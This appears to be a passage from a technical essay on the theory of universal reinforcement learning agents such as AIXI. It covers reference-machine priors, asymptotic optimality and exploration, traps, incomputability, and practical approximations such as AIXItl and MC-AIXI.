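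Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the pictures show more than a moving dot. Apples and grass exist only because of chemistry, and a reasoner that could simulate many possible universes might ask which laws allow such things. titotal answered with computer-generated pictures of an apple and of grass that required neither theory of gravity to produce. A program that draws an apple is far shorter than one that simulates a universe and then finds the apple in it, so a simplicity prior would not obviously favour the simulation.

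Taken literally, though, Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivially true of a reasoner that uses Solomonoff's prior, because it considers every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives. The important question is how much weight each one gets. Einstein's equations are very short in the notation of modern geometry, but a program that uses them also has to calculate the apple's path and turn it into pixels. If that makes it 1,000 bits longer than a program for constant acceleration, it starts with 2^(−1000) times the weight. The gap would be smaller on a reference machine with geometry built in.

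titotal seems right about the apple, but the example does not show that an ideal reasoner would learn slowly. The bound for prediction counts errors, and a predictor that assumes constant acceleration makes none at this resolution. It needs a better theory only when its predictions begin to fail, as they would if it watched Mercury for long enough, and those failures are the evidence it needs. An ideal reasoner could therefore get by with very little data and still be unable to recover facts that have left no trace in what it has seen. The code of a silent lock is such a fact. An agent could watch apples fall for a thousand years without saving itself a single try.

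### What would settle the question

The theorems cover classes of environments that are either too large or too small to show how much experience a universal agent would need to learn skills such as cooking and chemistry. The class of all computable environments includes these skills, if a computer can simulate them, but has no finite bound on the experience needed. Small MDPs have good bounds but don't include the skills. A convincing proof that a universal agent could learn them from scratch would need a class in between that includes the skills as the agent would actually meet them, through a camera and motors, with most of the relevant facts hidden.

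The bound would also have to be small, including its constants. Someone who makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day makes about 420 million in 20 years. At a million steps per environment, such a learner could choose among about 420 environments under MERL's general formula, even ignoring the constants and logarithms. Picking one of 420 takes fewer than nine bits of information. Almost everything that makes a real skill learnable would therefore have to come from structure that the general formula leaves out, such as visible intermediate results or parts that the agent can learn separately.

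Lattimore and colleagues leave open whether MERL, or some variant of it, already does as well as specialised algorithms in classes with helpful structure, such as finite MDPs. If it does, one general algorithm could benefit from that structure without anyone having to build it in.

The answer could also be no. Someone might show that a real skill contains the equivalent of a silent 40-bit lock, a set of choices that give no reward until all of them are right and that no quicker observation would reveal. No agent could then learn that skill from scratch in a human lifetime, except by luck. People who have the skill would have had to get it from other people or from evolution.

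## Whether experience can correct a bad prior

An agent can live long enough to learn a skill and still not learn it, because it never tries the action it would need to learn from. The actions AIXI tries depend on its prior, which depends on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the length of every program by at most a constant. This is enough for a predictor to recover from a bad prior. If the true program is ten bits longer on the new machine, the bound on the predictor's errors rises by about ten, and after those errors the bad prior no longer matters.

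AIXI's predictions are sure to become accurate only for the actions it takes, so experience may not correct the effect of a bad prior on its choices. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### An agent that never finds out

The two-program example from the first section shows the problem if the longer program has 10 bits instead of 5. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 10-bit program. The 3-bit program has weight 2^(−3) and the 10-bit program has weight 2^(−10), so the longer program's normalized weight is 1/129.

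If the agent plans ten steps ahead at every step, taking A ten times has an expected total reward of 5. Trying B first has an expected total of 128/129 × 4.5 + 1/129 × 10, or about 4.54, so the agent takes A. Both programs predicted the reward of 0.5 it receives, so their weights don't change. The agent therefore makes the same calculation at every later step and never tries B. If B would give a reward of 1, the agent misses half of the available reward for as long as it runs, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

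On a machine where the longer program has 5 bits, the same agent tries B immediately and keeps taking it. Five bits would add about five errors for a predictor, but here they reduce the reward by half a unit at every step. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that a Bayesian agent can also fail when it has a finite list of deterministic hypotheses and gives each one a weight above zero.

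A long enough horizon would solve this case. By the rule from the first section, the agent tries B once it looks more than 2^7, or 128, steps ahead, so an agent whose horizon grows with age will eventually try it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a similar general result of Hutter's. In finite MDPs where the agent can always get from any state to any other, a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if its horizon keeps growing, but may not if its horizon is fixed.

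### The indifference and dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter studied how much harm a choice of machine can do. Their *indifference prior* makes AIXI regard all actions as equally good. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps, it uses a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

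For every environment that rewards A but not B, there is now an equally long one that rewards B but not A. The agent can't learn from experience which of the two it is in, because the bit for the next step has not yet affected anything. Both actions therefore have the same expected reward at every step, so every policy is optimal, including one that ignores all observations.

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI obey a rule. Choose any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the left button. Now define an environment, "hell", that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows the rule, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first time it breaks it. Leike and Hutter mix the two:

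ξ′ = ½ · hell + (ε/2) · ξ

The weights need not add up to 1. After normalization, hell has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, these are about 99% and 1%.

Suppose the agent has obeyed throughout a history h. By Bayes' rule, its belief in hell is now

½ · hell(h) / (½ · hell(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

The history cancels out because hell and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens to an obedient agent. After a million steps of pressing the left button, the agent still assigns exactly the same probability to the right button leading to hell as it did at the start.

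Obeying the rule is also rational, given the agent's prior. If it breaks the rule, it earns nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so it expects no more than ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. It will obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter apply this to predicting bits. If the rule produces a correct guess one time in three, the agent earns 1/3 on average, which is less than someone flipping a coin would earn. An agent that cared only about its next reward would break the rule whenever it expected the prescribed guess to be wrong, because it would have nothing to lose.

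### Scores that depend on the machine

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score when the agent and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show that when the machines differ, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible, because a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that scores that badly.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. The new measure gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, where all rewards are 1. AIXI then scores at most ε, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. With a similar method, Leike and Hutter can bring the score of any computable policy within ε of the maximum, even if the policy does nothing.

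Legg's claim that AIXI marks the upper limit of intelligence therefore applies only relative to the chosen universal Turing machine. The same is true of the continuum of intelligence in the 2026 report, since two people who chose different machines could rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

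Pareto optimality, the weaker property that Hutter proved for AIXI, doesn't depend on the weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a given policy in one environment, there is a first history after which the two act differently. A program can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the policy does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't match or beat the policy in every environment. The program can be written down because it stores only one history and one action.

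### Asymptotic optimality

An agent with a bad prior might still recover eventually, and asymptotic optimality is the standard for such recovery. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions in terms of the agent's shortfall, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if its shortfall approaches zero in every environment of the class, and *weakly* so if its average shortfall over its life does. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare.

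Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action earns 0.5 at every step, and another action starts a period without reward that lasts nearly the agent's whole effective horizon.

1. Suppose AIXI kept setting out on expeditions forever. The later ones are so long that the true value of setting out shrinks towards zero.
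2. AIXI's estimates of its own value become accurate, so it would at some point set out while expecting almost nothing.
3. But the true environment never loses weight, because it never predicts wrongly. If it started with weight w, AIXI can always expect at least w/2 from its best plan, since the safe action earns 0.5 in that environment.
4. These two estimates contradict each other, so AIXI must at some point stop exploring.

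A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the untried action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI cannot tell the two environments apart, so it keeps receiving a reward of 0.5. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". His proof does not depend on the choice of reference machine, so it applies to every universal prior, however sensible.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through a numerical case with the environments from the previous section, where B starts to give a reward of 1 at an unknown step T or never does. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to B never giving this reward and 1/4 to T = 0, and spreads the rest over later values of T. Its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, trying B is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, while staying with A is worth 0.5, so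 the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets no reward. The weight on the hypothesis that B never gives reward is now 102/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries B again and will not find out if B starts giving reward at step 101.

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better, and their first results were mostly negative. No deterministic computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. Given such a policy, one can write an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy gets no reward there, although a reward of 1 was available at every step. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, incomputable policies fail too, because each proper exploration takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far. With ordinary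 discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists, but it is incomputable.

They also proved that no policy is strongly optimal, but Leike stresses that the proof covers only policies that never act at random. A random agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t. This probability approaches zero, but the agent never stops exploring, and between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 it can expect to explore about seven times. Random exploration alone isn't enough, because the agent also has to take account of what there is to learn. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one over an infinite lifetime.

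### Agents that explore more

Researchers have proposed several agents that keep AIXI's list of hypotheses but explore more than AIXI does. The example of the agent that never tried B shows how they differ.

An agent using Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, according to the current weights, and acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon before drawing again. Each draw picks the 10-bit program with probability 1/129. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent takes A for about 1,280 steps on average before it tries B. If B gives a reward of 1, that rules out the 3-bit program, and the agent stays with B.

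An optimistic agent acts on the hypothesis that predicts the most reward among those the evidence still allows. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for B, so the agent tries B immediately, whatever the weights, and drops that program if B yields nothing. Sunehag and Hutter use this idea to construct asymptotically optimal agents for given classes of environments. With infinitely many hypotheses, optimism has to be limited, because some program always predicts a very large reward for one more try.

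**Knowledge-seeking** agents value an observation by how much it changes their weights. The information gained is

Σ w(ν after) · log₂ (w(ν after) / w(ν before)), summed over all environments ν

Taking A yields no information. Taking B yields about 7 bits if it gives a reward and 0.011 bits if it doesn't, or 0.065 bits on average. A pure knowledge-seeker therefore tries B first, but it ignores reward. Lattimore's BayesExp maximizes reward most of the time and switches to a burst of knowledge-seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

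*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) goes further with an agent called Inq. At every step, Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more information it expects from one, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next action. It doesn't commit to finishing an expedition, because long commitments would repeatedly ruin its rewards. As long as the prior has finite entropy, meaning there is only a finite amount to learn, Inq's exploration dies out.

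| Agent | What approaches zero in every computable environment | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No such guarantee | – |
| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall | None |
| BayesExp | The average shortfall over the agent's life | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | The shortfall itself | Stays bounded |

These guarantees hold for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, so in this sense experience can correct a bad prior. But they don't limit how long the correction takes. Leike considers concrete rates of convergence impossible for a class of environments this large, which agrees with the earlier result that no finite sample-complexity bound holds for the class.

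The extra exploration can also do more harm than good for a long time. Leike imagines a row of slot machines in which arm 1 pays 1 − ε, one unknown arm pays 1, and all the others pay nothing. With 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.001, a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 takes arm 1 and gets 0.001 less per step than the best arm would give. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and then needs roughly 500,000 more steps to make up the reward it lost while searching.

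Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, compared such agents in small mazes, using short lists of hypotheses so that a computer could run them. On a 10 × 10 grid with a single reward dispenser, none of 50 runs of Thompson sampling found the dispenser in the first 50 steps, and the agent took far longer to get started than the Bayesian one. Agents built to seek knowledge behaved differently depending on how knowledge was defined. Those that sought percepts they could not predict got stuck watching random noise. The agent that sought changes in the weights it gave its hypotheses explored normally, because noise it already recognizes as noise does not change those weights.

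### Traps

All of this assumes that exploring is worth the risk, which may not be true in a world with traps. The definition of asymptotic optimality doesn't reflect this risk, because an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal, as Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge. Sample complexity has the same problem.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that strong asymptotic optimality can require an agent to keep taking potentially fatal risks. Suppose a world contains unlabelled bottles, and each drink has a 1% chance of killing the agent. A second world is identical until the agent has drunk n times, after which every reward is the maximum. An agent that stops after n − 1 drinks can't tell the two worlds apart, so in the second it never receives those maximum rewards. To be strongly asymptotically optimal in both, it has to take the nth drink. The same argument applies for every n, so the agent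 must keep drinking as long as it has bottles. Its chance of surviving 1,000 drinks is about 0.004%.

The theorem applies to any event. Either the event happens, or the agent eventually stops getting opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer destroy itself, like a person in a padded cell, has lost most of its freedom to act. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents if the opportunities come regularly.

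The proof assumes that the true world does not offer near-maximal rewards forever. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without that assumption. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and was bothered that he might be missing out.

This changes what Orseau's result implies about AIXI. An agent that stops exploring because it judges the risk too high may be behaving sensibly, as Cohen and colleagues remark, and I think they are right that asymptotic optimality is the wrong thing to demand in a dangerous world. But AIXI's judgement of the risk comes from its prior. The dogmatic prior can make it treat a harmless button as too dangerous to press, and a different prior could make it treat a deadly button as safe. AIXI can't learn from its own experience which kind of button it faces until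 it presses it.

One alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trusted to avoid disasters. In a simple test with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This modest guarantee looks useful, but Mentee's safety depends on what its mentor knows, so it doesn't learn from scratch.

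Asymptotic optimality is a more reasonable goal where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike proves that if the reward lost in recovering becomes small enough over time, and the discounting meets certain conditions, then an agent whose expected shortfall approaches zero also has sublinear regret, meaning that its average reward per step approaches that of the best policy followed from the beginning.

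### Natural machines and learned priors

A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose these machines. This reply is convincing for the indifference prior, because its machine's shortest program has more bits than the agent has steps in its life. For Hutter's agent, which lives for four billion steps, every program would begin with half a gigabyte of switches. An agent that lived for more steps than there are switches would also stop being indifferent.

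The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss because it requires only a small change to the original machine. An obvious test of whether a machine is natural is whether it and an ordinary machine can run each other's programs with short interpreters. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only 7 bits to run the original machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the original machine, the rule and ε, and it is short if the rule is as simple as pressing the left button. Leike and Hutter add that the test only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

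In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine arbitrarily. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, with moves more likely when the interpreter is short, and records how often each machine comes up. If the frequencies settled down, the machines that came up most could be considered natural. Müller found that no stable set of frequencies exists.

Symmetry seems to me a more promising criterion. A program that sends disobedient agents to hell is about as long as one that sends them to heaven, so a machine built without regard to either should give them similar weights. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Legg and Joel Veness for a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. If reversing the rewards never changes a program's length, no policy that ignores its percepts can score above 1/2, so an agent that does nothing can't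 be rated highly intelligent.

To succeed, this reply needs a criterion for reference machines that people accept for reasons other than its results, and a proof that AIXI does well on every reference machine that meets it. Leike and Hutter show that without such a restriction, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even at slot machines. The proof would restore some meaning to Legg–Hutter scores but would not overturn Orseau's theorem. It would have to cover ordinary bad luck as well as rigged reference machines, since a difference of only seven bits is enough to keep the agent from ever trying B.

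The other reply is that an agent can get its prior from data, as a predictor trained on human text does. Leike's analysis partly supports this. Bayesian agents may explore too little, but one given the history of a policy that explored enough can learn what it needs. For the agent with two programs, a record of one trial of B is enough. For the dogmatic agent, a record of one person who pressed the right button and went on earning rewards rules out the particular hell the agent expected from pressing it.

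The record has to contain the right actions, however. A million steps by people who only pressed the left button would leave the belief in hell at exactly 99%. No finite record excludes a hell that begins with the first disobedience *after* the record ends, either. A program for that hell has to store the date, which takes about 20 bits for a record of a million steps, so a reasonable machine gives it less weight than the version without a date. A rigged machine could still give it nearly all the weight. Learning the prior from data therefore makes the choice of reference machine less important, but not irrelevant.

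A record of other agents' lives can show an agent where the traps are, because it can include agents that fell into them. The agent can't safely learn this from its own experience.

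## Whether AIXI can be approximated

AIXI and the agents that explore more than it does weigh infinitely many programs, so no computer can run any of them as defined. AIXI can guide engineers only if a real program can approximate it, and can do so more closely with more computing power. Mathematicians have worked out how far AIXI is from being computable, and programmers have built small agents modelled on it.

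### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. No program can decide, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. But a program can guess "no", run the other program, and change its guess to "yes" if that program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, although nobody can tell in general whether a "no" is final. A problem is *limit-computable* if a program can solve it by revising its guess until it settles on the right answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that any model of a perfect agent must at least be limit-computable to guide practical research.

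Solomonoff's prior can be approximated from below. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−program length) to its estimate for a string each time a program prints that string, but nobody can tell how much further the estimate will rise.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whatever the reference machine. If a program could, an environment could run it and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program does, and 1 forever once the agent deviates. AIXI would learn to predict the zeros, so the reward it expects from following the program would approach 0. But, as in Orseau's proof, the true environment never loses weight, so AIXI would always expect at least some fixed positive reward from deviating. It would eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the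 program computes its actions.

Limit computation can fail when two actions are tied. Suppose both are worth exactly 0.6. A program's estimates might be 0.598 and 0.599 at one moment, then 0.5996 and 0.5995, and the apparent winner could keep changing forever. The program would then never settle on an action, even though either would do. This problem can be avoided by accepting an agent that is only within ε of optimal, since the program can then keep its current choice until the other action leads by some small margin. Because both estimates converge, the program switches only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter prove that for every ε > 0 there is a limit-computable agent whose value is always within ε of AIXI's.

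Whether a version of AIXI within ε of optimal is limit-computable depends on the definition of value. Hutter's original definition for an endless lifetime counts only futures in which the environment keeps responding forever. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops responding, while B gives a reward of 0.01 and then zeros forever. An agent using this definition chooses B. The definition also makes even the ε-optimal version not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter therefore prefer a definition that counts each reward as it arrives, under which the agent chooses A.

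They prove their often repeated conclusion that AIXI is not limit-computable only for Hutter's original definition. For the definition they prefer, they prove that exact optimality is not limit-computable in at least one environment, but their lower bound for AIXI itself shows only that it is incomputable.

A computer still cannot run the limit-computable agent to completion. On a suitably chosen reference machine, the observations encode the number of a program, and the agent then chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if that program halts, and otherwise the environment eventually stops responding. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must choose correctly every time, which would require solving the halting problem.

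If the agent knows its environment, and that environment is computable and always responds, a program can find an ε-optimal policy in finite time. AIXI's incomputability therefore comes more from considering every program as a hypothesis than from planning.

### Searching through all programs

Hutter's own computable substitute is AIXItl. It gives up on weighing every environment and instead searches for a good policy among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per action. Each candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is its claim about how much reward it expects under the universal mixture ξ. AIXItl works as follows:

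1. Before it starts to act, it goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps every program that it can prove never overrates itself.
2. At each step of its life, it runs all the programs it has kept, for at most t computing steps each.
3. It takes the action recommended by the program with the highest rating.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so running each for t steps takes time of the order t·2^l per action. The initial search through proofs takes additional time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. With t = 1,000,000 and l = 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of text, a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 40 billion years per action.

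Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per action, and has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. Nobody has to write such a program for AIXItl to match its rating. However, AIXItl uses 2^l times as much computing as the programs it is compared with. A program with the same amount of computing might do far better, so AIXItl is not bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense.

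Critics accurately call AIXItl brute-force search. Hutter himself compared it to monkeys typing at random, where the difficulty is picking the right monkey without human help. More computing power barely helps. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10^10, which would let AIXItl consider programs only 33 bits longer.

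Algorithms for general problem solving use the same kind of search. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, looks for a solution that a computer can check, such as the factors of a number. It runs all programs at once and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−length). If an l-bit program would find the solution in t seconds, Levin's method takes about t·2^l seconds. That is about 12 days for a 20-bit program that runs in one second, and about 35,000 years for a 40-bit program that runs in the same time.

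In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter managed to turn most of this multiplying factor into a starting cost. His algorithm spends part of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the given problem within some time limit. It spends another part calculating those limits for the current input, and the rest running whichever program has the best limit so far. For any program p with a provable time limit t_p, the total time on input x is at most

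5·t_p(x) + d·(time to calculate t_p(x)) + c

On large enough inputs, the method is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program with a provable limit, if the limit is quick to calculate. But d grows exponentially with the length of p and its time limit, and c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof takes 1,000 bits, c is greater than 10^300 steps. In the theorem, c counts as a constant because it doesn't depend on the input, but no computer will ever finish that many steps. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes such algorithms as impractical in general, though Jürgen Schmidhuber has applied related methods successfully in some cases.

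Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, searches for improvements to itself. It starts with any ordinary problem-solving program, part of which searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, the available information about its environment, and the reward it should maximise. When it proves that a rewrite of its code would bring more expected reward than continuing to search, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search.

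Unlike AIXItl, a machine of this design can be useful from the beginning if its first program is good. But it avoids the huge constant only if useful proofs are short enough to find, and it can't make a change unless it can prove the benefit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proofs with tests. A coding agent built on a pretrained language model rewrote its own code, and the researchers kept a growing collection of working versions to modify further. Testing made self-rewriting practical but gave up the guarantee that each change would be an improvement.

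### What short programs and fast programs cannot do

A short, fast algorithm cannot be nearly as powerful as Solomonoff's predictor. Legg (2006) proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof takes any predictor p and builds a sequence by running p on the bits so far and then writing the opposite of its prediction. A program for this sequence consists of p and a wrapper of perhaps 100 bits. If p is 10,000 bits long, a program of 10,100 bits can therefore generate a sequence on which p gets every bit wrong. Legg also proved that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that complexity, although such predictors exist.

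The sequences in Legg's proof take longer to compute than the predictor's own predictions. If a short predictor only has to learn sequences whose programs run within a known time limit, it can test every program up to that limit, as AIXItl does with policies. A designer can therefore make the predictor simpler by giving it more computing time. A large neural network relies on complexity instead, since its trained weights contain a great deal of information. That information had to come from data, so the theorem limits what the short training program could do without data.

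Cryptography limits how well Solomonoff's predictor can be approximated, even on sequences that are easy to compute. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed, say 256 bits, into a long sequence that nobody can feasibly tell from coin flips. By the earlier bound for prediction, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 256 errors, plus one for each bit of the generator's code. If the generator is secure, any program that people could actually run will get about half the bits wrong, which is about 500,000 errors in a million bits. In that case, no such program can approximate Solomonoff's predictor on every sequence that has a short, fast program.

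An example from online forums uses hashes to show how AIXItl could fail to learn at all. A hash function's output is easy to compute but practically impossible to trace back to its input. In a hypothetical version of the example, an agent sees a thousand 256-bit hashes of random 100-bit inputs early in its life. Every hypothesis about the environment has to reproduce these hashes, either by storing each one directly in 256 bits or by storing its input in 100. A candidate program can count only the hypotheses it can check, so knowing a single input lets it prove a rating that is 2^156 times higher.

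AIXItl with l = 10,000 runs every program of that length, and the highest ratings go to those that happen to contain the inputs of nearly a hundred hashes. A program that used 1,000 of its bits for better planning would have to leave out ten inputs, and its rating would fall by a factor of 2^1,560. Better planning might raise the expected reward by a factor of only 100, from 0.01 to 1. AIXItl therefore follows programs with hardly any room for learning or planning. AIXI avoids this problem because it considers every possible input.

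An agent connected to the internet would constantly see encrypted data, so this failure can matter even when nobody has designed the environment maliciously. A different way of rating programs might avoid it, but the example shows that a proof of optimality within limits t and l does not ensure sensible behaviour.

### MC-AIXI

Like AIXI, practical approximations plan using a weighted mixture of hypotheses, but they draw on a much smaller set. The best known is MC-AIXI, which Veness and colleagues presented as the first computationally feasible approximation.

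Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. Each tree sets how many recent bits to use as context in each situation, and counts how often a 0 or a 1 followed each context. If the next bit was 1 on nine of the ten occasions when a context came up, the tree predicts another 1 with probability (9 + ½)/(10 + 1), or about 0.86. Trees with fewer branches get more prior weight. Context-tree weighting computes the exact weighted average of the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to that depth.

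The planner replaces expectimax with random sampling. In tic-tac-toe, the agent has nine actions and the encoding allows 19,683 observations, so a full search nine steps ahead would cover about 10^47 futures. MC-AIXI needed only 2,500 simulated futures per move. In each simulation, it follows the tree of futures it has already explored, preferring actions that have done well or that it has seldom tried. It then adds a new branch, uses the learned model to simulate random actions up to its horizon, and updates its estimates. This is a version of the search that Go programs used at the time.

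Veness and colleagues tested it on eight small tasks and reported the resources it needed to play nearly optimally.

| Task | What the agent has to work out | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | How to find the goal among four cells that look alike | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | A route to the cheese when several places look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
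| Tiger | When to stop listening and open a door | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sitting to listen and standing to open | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | How to reach a corner with no useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | The legal moves and how to beat a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | That the opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
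| Kuhn poker | When to bet in a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The scores are consistent with the optimum where it can be calculated. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. The opponent wins this way in a third of the random rounds, so one round in four is a certain win and the average is 0.25. In the tiger task, the agent loses 1 point each time it listens and 100 if it opens the wrong door. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. Listening until one door leads by two reports earns about 1.08 per step, and chance could explain the difference from the measured 1.12 over 5,000 steps. In tic-tac-toe, a win gives 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no agent can average more than 0.67.

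MC-AIXI needed a lot of experience to get these results. At one decision a second, its five million steps of a three-card poker game would take 58 days. It needed this much partly because of how it explored. Planning far enough ahead to account for the value of exploring took too much computation, so the experimenters made the agent act at random with a probability that fell over time. In tic-tac-toe, it still chose 61% of its actions at random after 500,000 steps. The experimenters also chose the encoding, tree depth, horizon and exploration schedule separately for each task.

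The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. After 250,000 steps it avoided walls, looked for food and ran away from ghosts. It hadn't learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its score was still improving with more experience and more search.

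Veness and colleagues showed that the theory can lead to a working design, but their agent does not approach AIXI as it gets more computing power. It predicts using context trees, and if their depth is fixed, it approaches the best agent for a world that trees of that depth can describe. In Pac-Man, each step takes 26 bits and the trees go back 96 bits, so its predictions depend on less than four steps of history. A key picked up five steps earlier would not affect them unless something in that recent history still showed it. Deeper trees would cover more history, but Veness and colleagues say that tasks requiring a large tree would take prohibitive amounts of experience, and that expecting the agent to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic.

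Planning further ahead also mattered little on most of these tasks. When the experimenters replaced the search tree with a simpler method that only compares the average outcome of each first action, six of the eight scores stayed the same or fell by no more than 0.03. But on the extended tiger task, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 because the agent had to carry out several actions in the right order.

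### Gridworlds and built-in knowledge

In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter extended the earlier maze experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They found that even a tiny world has too many hypotheses to list explicitly. A 6 × 6 grid whose tiles are each empty or a wall has 2^36 possible layouts, about 70 billion, too many to fit in their computer's memory.

They therefore built some knowledge of the environment into their agents. One model included the layout of a 10 × 10 maze and left open only which tile dispensed rewards, so there were at most 100 hypotheses. Another left open the locations of both walls and dispensers but treated each tile separately, so it could be updated with little computation and without listing whole mazes.

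AIXI did significantly better with the second model, although it started with less information. With the first model, the agent had nothing left to learn once it found a dispenser, and it stayed there. With the second, it always had more to learn, so it explored more and was less likely to get stuck early. But with either model, the agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a 20 × 20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found the better one.

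Planning again limited the agents' performance. They had an effective horizon of about 100 steps, but computing limits let them plan only six steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues also found that AIXI did worse when rewards were guaranteed than when they came 75% of the time. Guaranteed rewards let the agent eliminate hypotheses so quickly that few remained for the planner to sample. An exact planner would not have this problem, so the approximation can change both an agent's behavior and its performance.

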